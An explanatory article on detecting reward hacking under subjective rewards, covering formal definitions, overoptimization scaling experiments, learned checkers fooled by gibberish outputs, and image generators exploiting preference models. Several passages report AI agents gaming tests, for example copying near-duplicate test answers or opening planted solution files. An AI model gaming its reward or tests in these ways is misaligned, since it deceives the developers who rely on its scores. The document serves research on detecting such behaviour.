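# Detecting reward hacking when the target is subjective

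## What reward hacking means when quality is a matter of judgement

Reward hacking, or gaming, happens when training raises a model's score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. On a verifiable task, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with tests, checking the result usually exposes the problem. Beauty, good prose and general quality have no known answer to check against, so we can only compare one judge's opinion with that of another judge, who also makes mistakes.

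Image generators provide a clear example of reward hacking. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image model to score well on HPSv2, an existing model trained on records of which pictures people prefer. The score kept rising during training, but the pictures became over-saturated. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports the same tendency when HPS is the only reward.

The *target* is what the people running the training want more of, here pictures that people like. The *policy* is the model being trained, here the image generator. HPSv2 is the *training judge*, and its score is the *proxy reward*, which training raises in place of the target. Some training judges, including HPSv2, are *reward models*, which developers fit to human preferences so that every output gets a score. Others are *LLM judges*, language models prompted or trained to grade outputs. The HPSv2 score only went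 up, so evidence of the decline had to come from a *reference judge*, a person, model or panel that took no part in the training. A reference judge provides better evidence than the training judge, but it can still be wrong.

The same model can be the target of optimization or the reference judge. HPSv2 was the reference judge in an experiment from *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), where optimization raised an aesthetic score while scores from HPSv2 and a second preference model, ImageReward, fell. An aesthetic score can also come from a surprisingly simple model. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes the LAION predictor as a linear projection of the list of numbers with which CLIP, a model that relates images to text, represents a picture. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results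 to estimate how beautiful people will find the picture.

There are two common ways to raise such a number. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs for one prompt, the training judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In GRPO, the version that Wang and colleagues studied, the policy makes a group of images for one prompt, the judge scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each round makes images above the mean more likely and images below it less likely. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the reward hacking to the division. Because of it, a pair of images with scores of 0.300 and 0.301 pushes the policy as hard as a pair with 0.1 and 0.9, so a trivial quirk of the judge can steer the whole run. Neither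 method has access to the target, so both select for whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. This selection, usually called *optimization pressure*, gets stronger as n or the number of training steps grows.

### Two definitions, each with a true reward inside

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

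J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a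 true reward of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first plan higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless. Language models and image generators sample their outputs at random, so the proxies used to train them are normally hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, since a training run may never reach the bad policy.

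Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin instead with the reason anyone trusts a proxy, which is that it looked right on familiar behaviour. They fix a reference policy, for a language model typically the version that existed before training on the proxy. (An earlier preprint says "base policy"; the term has nothing to do with a reference judge.) A proxy reward R̃ qualifies as a proxy at all only if it correlates with the true reward R on what the reference policy does, with a correlation r > 0. Hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for R̃, ends up with less true reward than the reference policy:

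J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R).

One test uses a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving and leaves everyone behind them stuck. The correlation breaks because training leads the cars to drive in ways people don't.

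The two definitions give different results on runs that are common in practice. Suppose a story-writing model improves for 500 steps and then declines, while its score rises throughout, and at step 1,000 it still writes better than it did at the start. The checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from steps 500 and 1,000 satisfy the inequality of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because the policy is still better than it was at the start. Now suppose the score climbs while the stories get no better or worse. Neither definition applies, although whoever paid for the training would probably say the model had gamed its judge. Detection work needs the looser, everyday sense of reward hacking, which also covers this case.

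Both definitions also take for granted that R exists, a function that gives every output a number. Skalse and colleagues use it only to put policies in order. Laidlaw and colleagues need more, since a correlation depends on the sizes of the rewards too. In the traffic simulator this is no problem: R is total commute time with a minus sign. Nobody has R for a poem. What people can supply is judgements, typically about which of two outputs is better, and the standard Bradley–Terry model then assumes that hidden scores lie behind the choices. The probability that someone prefers output i to output j is

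1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)),

where a larger β means noisier choices. The scores are a product of that assumption. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who build on the same model, describe the reward behind human preferences as "never observed". An investigator can of course put a reference judge's score in the place of R and compute either condition. The result is then a finding about two judges, and if both err in the same direction the computation will show nothing wrong.

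### Three ways to lack an answer key

"There is no ground truth" can mean quite different things, and what would count as detecting gaming depends on which of them is meant.

Some questions about quality have factual answers that take too much work to check. Examples are whether a source article supports everything in a summary and whether a generated picture contains a duplicated limb, a flaw that Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found under every reward they trained with. Such questions have factual answers even when raters disagree. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites a large collection of rated summaries in which human raters agreed only 73% of the time on whether the article supported the summary, although the article's contents were the same for all of them. Detecting gaming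 here means showing that the score rose while the true error rate, estimated by carefully checking a sample, did not fall. Anyone who doubts the reference judge can have the sample checked more closely.

In other cases the target is what a specified group of people would prefer, such as subscribers to a picture service or regular readers of crime fiction. A sample of the group can be used to estimate its preferences, even though no single output is correct. Gaming then appears as a proxy reward that rises while the *win rate* stays flat or falls. The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which members of the group prefer the trained policy's output to an earlier checkpoint's. This test only works once someone has named the group. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in images as scores that increase while humans judge the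 pictures to be worse, which becomes a usable test once one specifies which humans. Gehrmann argues that the preferences built into a reward model depend on the application and on the policies of the organization behind it, so two developers may well name different groups and both be right.

The hardest case is when people disagree and nobody has settled whose preferences count. A true reward may then not exist even in principle. For example, if three readers rank three stories A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities. More commonly, half of an audience likes ornate prose and half can't stand it, so the average score describes neither half. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces part of the problem to training that reduces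 diverse and context-dependent values to a single number. If the score rises while every group reports a decline by its own standards, evaluators can call it gaming without deciding whose taste matters. But if one group sees an improvement and another a decline, the policy has moved toward some people's taste, and evaluators can call that gaming only if they have decided whom the training was for.

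A single training run usually mixes these cases. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe that preference data conflate realism with annotators' tastes, since annotators favour well-formed faces but also have their own ideas of what looks attractive. They therefore derive a separate reward for realism by training a classifier to tell real images from generated ones, without preference labels. Over-saturation is hard to classify because it is a measurable departure from the colours of real photographs but also a style some people enjoy. The saturated pictures in the opening case are a clear failure if the model's developer wanted photographs, but if the developer wanted pictures that a particular audience likes, someone has to ask that audience whether it likes them.

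### The gold-model experiment

Tracing a decline in quality through a training run takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on training language models with human feedback, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

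The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell.

To measure optimization pressure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it began. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

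best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of later tests up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which means that it took more optimization before the gold score began to fall. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

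The gold score can keep rising even as the proxy score pulls further ahead of it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, so the gold score gains only a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of what the proxy gains, which is half if the variances are equal. This widens the gap but doesn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to optimization moving the outputs away from the kind the proxy was trained on, until features that used to indicate quality no longer do. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

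Researchers still use this design, and Aouad and colleagues repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Its advantage is that researchers can get the "true" score for any output at any checkpoint by running a model. But the gold model is itself a stand-in, a reward model fitted to the choices of human labellers. Gao and colleagues name the gap between such labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work, since labellers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to be what they asked for. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model whose labels it was trained on. If the proxy has learned one of the gold model's weaknesses from those labels, a policy that exploits the weakness raises both scores and appears to be improving.

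Laidlaw and colleagues encountered this problem in their language-model test, where they too used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Without a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. In their four other environments, they also trained a policy on the true reward itself, as an upper limit for comparison. They left that run out for the language model because they had found that a policy could hack the larger model as well under enough optimization pressure.

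## Why subjective targets are easier to game than checkable ones

With numbers put in, the quality-plus-error model from Gao and colleagues shows how much an inaccurate judge costs.

### The best of a hundred outputs

Suppose a policy writes 100 stories for one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each story's quality X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's error Z is independent of X and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The score is X + Z.

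Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508, which makes the winner's expected score

2.508 × √(1 + σ²).

Quality accounts for 1 part in 1 + σ² of the variance, and the same fraction of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality is therefore

2.508 / √(1 + σ²).

If σ = 1, the winner scores 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55 on average, and half of that, 1.77, is quality. If σ = 0.2, it scores 2.508 × 1.020 = 2.56, of which 2.46 is quality. A perfect judge would have found a story of quality 2.51. The same calculation for other numbers of stories gives:

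| Stories to choose from | Score, σ = 1 | Quality, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 0.2 | Quality, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.31 | 3.18 |

The accurate judge (σ = 0.2) finds a better story among 100 than the noisy judge (σ = 1) finds among 1,000. Yet the noisy judge would do fairly well in an ordinary test. Its scores correlate with quality at 1/√(1 + σ²) = 0.71, a formula that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives for independent error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a judge's accuracy on pairs to the loss from optimizing its score. On a random pair of stories, the noisy judge picks the better one 75% of the time, and the accurate judge does so 94% of the time. If a judge of fiction were right on 75% of pairs, error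 would therefore make up half of the winning story's score.

The exact figures assume a normal distribution, which real scores don't follow closely. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the scores departed from it mainly in the tails, where best-of-n selects its responses.

### How selection can lower quality

Both quality columns of the table rise with the number of stories, so independent normal error cannot explain the declines that people observe.

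One possible reason subjective targets are easier to game is that errors in their scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, selecting for ever higher scores brings expected quality back to the average. This happens because an extreme score then almost always comes from a very large error on an ordinary output.

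A cruder example is a judge that scores every story perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to a random one in fifty. When the judge picks from 10 stories, the expected quality of its pick is about 1.27, since most groups of 10 contain no story with the bonus. A group of 100 usually contains at least one, and a story with the bonus then wins whatever its quality, so the expected quality drops to about 0.79. With 1,000 stories it recovers to about 1.8, because about 20 stories get the bonus and the judge picks the best of them. Heavy-tailed error prevents this recovery, because larger groups keep producing larger errors.

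Kwa and colleagues also show that a penalty on KL divergence can fail to help. Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's outputs gets an undeserved score of 10,000. The average score rises by about 10, although the other 999 outputs are unchanged. If the distribution of scoring errors has a heavy enough tail, such outputs were already not very rare, so making them this common adds almost no divergence.

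Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extremely high scores found nothing that a policy could easily use. They took this as evidence of light tails, though their search was not exhaustive. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 can make only bounded errors. Heavy tails are therefore a doubtful explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent.

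An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that even a slight dependence between a judge's errors and the true quality can be enough. The judge is exactly right about outputs whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre outputs in between, its error has a mean of zero and a variance of 4, so it is unbiased at every level of quality. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to about 0.34, because mediocre outputs with large positive errors now far outnumber excellent ones. However much higher the threshold goes, the average never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, while the calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre band, but either way quality stops improving. A judge whose errors grew as quality fell would do similar damage.

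Quality can also fall because the features that please the judge take up space. A 500-word story that uses 100 words on lush description has 400 left for the plot. Early in training, the policy can make room by cutting repetition and clumsy sentences, which raises both the score and the quality. Once those are gone, more description means less plot. Kwa and colleagues take this argument about limited resources from earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Such a limit would produce the rise and fall that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as common. Stopping training early can prevent the fall, but the same paper points out that it can also give up true reward.

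In one robotics study, researchers could switch off the judge's errors. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a judge scores N candidate actions by predicting their results, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. With a perfect judge, a larger N raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. But on one group of human-safety tasks, with a judge that exaggerated how strongly the robot responds, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The paper highlights this group because it shows the effect clearly, so the size of the fall isn't typical, but it does show that choosing from more candidates can make results worse when the judge has a consistent flaw.

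### Errors that training can learn

Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to exploit a judge's errors when they recur with some feature of the output, but it gains little from purely random errors. If a judge overrates one ornate story by chance, it is just as likely to underrate the next, and over thousands of stories these errors cancel out. Best-of-n can still pick a story that was overrated by chance, but the policy can't learn anything from that error.

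The main reason to expect trouble with judges of taste is that a policy can exploit their systematic errors. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to any story with an ornate first paragraph. A policy can change its openings far more easily than it can learn to construct a plot. In a group of eight stories of equal merit, the ones with ornate openings score above the mean, and the next update makes them more common. Nothing later in the process corrects the error. A program with a wrong shortcut may pass one test and fail the next, but the judge rewards the ornate opening every time.

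In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out how such an error spreads when a checker accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by a third, but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%. Wrong answers also contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones, so, other things equal, an error spreads faster as it becomes more common. Training can counteract this if reinforcing the features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones also moves the policy away from the accepted errors.

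Practitioners often claim that learned judges are easier to exploit than fixed rules. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, makes this claim without measuring it. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems with different checkers, all of which compared the model's answer with a known answer.

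More than 99% of the answers that hand-written rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. These wrong rejections slow training down, but a policy can't gain reward from them.

Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. With an off-the-shelf model, average accuracy on the test problems peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They next fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On a fixed set of difficult cases, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, measured by GPT-4o on a sample of answers using the answer key, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single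 opening brace or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as a correct solution.

So a checker can become more accurate on ordinary answers and easier to game at the same time. But not every learned checker was hacked. The off-the-shelf model wasn't hacked during training, although Huang and colleagues could fool it with planted nonsense and suspected that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. A third checker, which gave verdicts without written reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout. More accurate judges can also help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time was exploited less than one that agreed 76–82% of the time, though the exploitation never stopped.

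Huang and colleagues varied the judge but used only problems with known answers. No published experiment seems to compare a subjective task with a checkable one using the same policy and optimization pressure. Such an experiment would be hard to design because it needs a common measure of how far each task had been gamed, and for the subjective task that measure would itself be an opinion. The case that subjective targets are easier to game rests on the argument about systematic errors and on indirect evidence like Huang and colleagues' results.

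### Checkable tasks are hacked too

Some of the highest recorded rates of hacking come from tasks with exact scores. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small prediction problems in which they could use a shortcut to raise the public test score. In one, the test set contained near-copies of the training examples, so an agent could copy the answers instead of predicting them. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and telling the agents not to cheat lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

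*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a file containing the solution. The average hack rate across twelve models was 17.2%, and it tended to rise as the games got harder. These figures don't show whether taste is easier to game, because both benchmarks test whether finished models take planted shortcuts, whereas the worry about a judge of taste is what a policy learns from the judge's scores. An exact check can even be the more tempting target, since exploiting one hole in a test suite may earn full marks at once, while an ornate opening earns half a point from a judge of taste.

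A suspected hack is easier to confirm when the target is checkable. Prasad and colleagues kept back a second test set without the shortcut. On the problems scored by prediction error, the median gap between the public and hidden results was 1.005 for runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden results, so this doesn't independently validate their labels, but anyone can recompute the scores and see whether an improvement was real. Roth and colleagues don't need a judge, because their software records whether an agent opened the solution file. These checks cover only the hacks that the designers thought to plant, and they don't remove judgement altogether. In a third problem from Prasad and colleagues, the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to predict, and the two judges often disagreed about which runs were hacking. One judge found hacking in 11.7%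 of the runs and the other in 21.0%.

Moya and colleagues prove that without such an outside check, even a complete record of training is useless for detecting reward hacking. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every answer it accepts correct in one and some wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the policy trains in the same way and leaves the same record of answers, rewards and updates. An alarm based on that record must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

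The proof concerns tasks with right answers, where the remedy is an audit that checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. Moya and colleagues show that training with even partial audits can reduce accepted errors and raise correctness. An auditor can test a program on new inputs, but can only check a story by asking another judge. The claim that gaming is harder to confirm when the target is subjective is therefore firmer than the claim that it is easier to do, and it holds even where the gaming is mild.

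### Splitting taste into checkable parts

Some parts of a subjective target can be checked. A program can measure whether a web page's text has enough contrast and whether the page overflows a phone screen, even though nobody can compute whether the page is beautiful. If developers reward such parts directly, they leave less for a fallible judge to decide.

The quality-plus-error model shows the expected gain from splitting quality into parts. Suppose that quality is the sum of two independent parts, each with half the variance, and that a program measures one part perfectly while nobody measures the other. The best of 100 outputs by the measured part has an expected score and an expected quality of 1.77. The noisy judge's pick had the same expected quality but an expected score of 3.55. Splitting therefore corrects the inflated score but does not improve the winner. If the two parts compete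 for space, the unmeasured one will decline.

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried the approach on web pages. Before a measurement could enter the reward, it had to match expert designers' judgments on at least 85% of the pairs it could distinguish. It also had to give stable results, fall when the relevant feature was damaged, and recover when the feature was repaired. The researchers then built pages to exploit each measurement, and rejected any measurement that ranked these above pages the experts liked in more than 20% of pairs.

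Seven of 16 computed measurements passed, including contrast, consistent type sizes and accessibility, as did six of the ten dimensions that LLM judges scored. Colour palette, alignment and three of the four composition measurements failed. The evidence for these decisions is thin because the researchers had only 240 expert-labelled pairs, and they calculated that estimating agreement to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs for each dimension.

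They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the reward. On kinds of task it had not trained on, its score on an index of design measurements rose from 0.598 to 0.700. The index includes some of the measurements that training had rewarded, so the blinded expert comparisons are better evidence. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60.0% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 55.1% to 64.7%). The trained model also won 56.9% of 800 comparisons against a model that had received simpler training. The gains are real but modest, and most of the advantage disappeared when the model could no longer inspect and revise its pages as it worked.

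Pages for different clients also became slightly more alike. Their distinctiveness score fell from 0.47 to 0.454, and distinctiveness was the only one of seven success criteria the project missed. On most tasks, no term in the reward protected distinctiveness. On tasks meant to encourage a particular style, 80% of the reward came from judges that favoured a common taste.

The parts were also proxies that a policy could exploit. Choubey and colleagues note that a page can score well for consistent spacing by using the same gap everywhere. A second measurement, of whether related items sit close together, was supposed to catch this, but it failed the admission tests, so the reward includes the spacing measurement without it. On three of the seven task families, a policy could also earn more than the permitted 0.4 out of 1 without solving the task. For example, one task asked for a version of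 a desktop page that worked on phones, and the unchanged page earned 0.48 because its buttons still worked.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, made a similar trade for computer games. They found that language models tended to rate any game 7 out of 10 for creativity, so they gave that rating a weight of 0.15 in a reward whose positive weights add up to 0.90. Most of the rest depends on whether a game's rules differ from those of its predecessor and from an archive of 774 known mechanics. They call the result an engineering proxy. They also halve the reward of any game that fails a runtime test. The part of this test that always runs only inspects the code, for things like balanced brackets and a game loop that something calls, although they argue that optimization can't game the test because it executes the code. Running the game in a browser is optional, and a dull game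 can pass that step too, because it only has to draw something and report no errors.

Choubey and colleagues propose several repairs that they have not yet evaluated. They would reward distinctiveness by testing whether a page follows the style its client asked for, add a judged score for layout, change the scoring of the three families that rewarded unsolved tasks, and vary the checks that the model can see during training. They have already built a rule that sets a family aside for human review when its judged reward rises but a held-out judge's score doesn't, but they did not measure whether experts think the training schedule that includes this rule improves the pages. The style test and the layout score would put more judgement back into the reward, so each would have to pass the same tests for exploits as the earlier measurements.

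## What gaming looks like in images and in prose

Developers often diagnose reward hacking by inspecting the trained model's outputs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* warns that this is unreliable and hard to quantify, and that the first images to go wrong differ only slightly from normal ones. Inspection is still a sensible first step, because the kind of flaw suggests which weakness of the training judge to test for.

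### One image generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro, with four different rewards. The first was HPSv2, the preference model from the opening example, which they call HPS. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that can check whether an image contains the things its prompt names. The third was an alignment model, a language model that accepts images and was fine-tuned by its developers to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with the detector. The researchers trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores throughout, including the ones used as rewards.

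Each reward mostly improved the scores closest to it. Training on the detector or the alignment model steadily raised that reward but lowered an aesthetic score, HPS, and DeQA (a learned measure of image quality). Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon after. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. PickScore, another model of human preferences, showed no consistent improvement under any of the four rewards.

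The pictures changed in ways that match the rewards. After training on HPS, Janus-Pro produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that the scene looked unreal, and it placed and drew objects less accurately. Adding the detector to HPS didn't fix the saturation. Training on the detector or the alignment model led to simpler scenes with the requested object in the centre. That makes sense, since a cow that fills the frame is easy to detect and a richer background adds no reward.

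*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* reports a similar trade-off in an image generator optimized for CLIP alone, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and a second preference score by 4.4%. A check at step 200 would have shown almost nothing wrong, because the CLIP score was already up 3.4% and neither preference score had dropped by as much as 0.1%.

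### Flaws that the judges miss

Hong and colleagues also found malformed objects under all four rewards, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, an object whose outline appeared twice, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They treat these flaws as the common form of reward hacking in image generation, because a policy can raise any of the rewards without learning to draw coherent objects.

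A test of whether the judges detect such flaws used 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had marked one as clean and the other as flawed. A judge earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Judge | What it measures | Clean higher | Tie | Flawed higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
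| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Alignment model | Match with prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | Absence of flaws | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

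HPS did about as well as a coin toss on one kind of flaw, though *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* reports that it predicts which picture people prefer in 73% of ordinary pairs. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often and still be no help in detecting a particular flaw, and a developer who knew only the 73% figure would have no warning of this.

Metrics with similar accuracies can also have different weaknesses. The detector and the alignment model gave tied scores to more than 70% of the pairs. When the detector's scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 46 of 59 cases. The detector usually fails by scoring both images the same, so training on it creates little pressure to remove a flaw. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA never gave a pair tied scores, and both scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. A policy trained on either one could be rewarded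 for whatever raised the flawed images' scores.

In one pair of pictures, the prompt asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster. HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. The alignment model gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gave both 0.9. Training a policy on any one of these scores would not have favored the clean picture.

The test shows that the judges overlook flaws, but not that training causes them. Janus-Pro may have drawn bad rackets from the start, especially the small version with 1 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues didn't count flawed images before and after training, but they tracked ArtifactReward, their own measure of flaws, and found that none of the four rewards improved it meaningfully. This suggests that training failed to remove the flaws. Showing that training added them would require comparing images from the starting checkpoint with later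 ones.

### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward is a question put to an existing model. Hong and colleagues show an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open language model that accepts pictures, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. They read off the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no" and compute

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

so an image that the model considers clean scores close to 1.

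The researchers optimized the wording of the question and left the model unchanged. They started with about 200 labelled images and a plain question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, an automatic procedure collected images the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model analyze the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors as flaws to look for, and excludes deliberate artistic styles and intentional surrealism, such as a melting clock in a surrealist painting.

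The 80% accuracy is the best in the table, but it may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to refine the question. ArtifactReward still ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of those pairs. Once it is added to the reward, a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

### Did training make the pictures less realistic?

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and tested the results on WISE, a benchmark that gives separate marks for realism and aesthetics. These are the marks for the models trained on HPS, on a scale from 0 to 1:

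| Training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism at both model sizes but lowered aesthetics somewhat, a drop the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. The first two rows only partly fit their description of the HPS-trained model's pictures as over-saturated and unrealistic. Training on HPS lowered the realism score from 0.55 to 0.47 in the 7-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 0.36 to 0.45 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

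*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, another fallible judge, to grade every picture. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts that hint at their subject. For example, one asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the picture should show mooncakes. GPT-4o receives the prompt, an explanation of it and the image, and gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, without giving reasons. For realism, 0 means physically implausible and clearly artificial, 1 means minor inconsistencies, and 2 means indistinguishable from a photograph.

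This coarse scale is one possible explanation. The original small model averaged only about 0.7 out of 2 for realism, so many of its pictures must have received a 0. If training turned a shapeless blob into a recognizable cow in lurid colours, the mark could rise from 0 to 1. The larger model started higher, so it had fewer blobs to fix and more realism to lose. The other results loosely fit this explanation. All four rewards raised realism in the small model, but in the large one only the alignment model and the combined reward raised it, while HPS and the detector lowered it.

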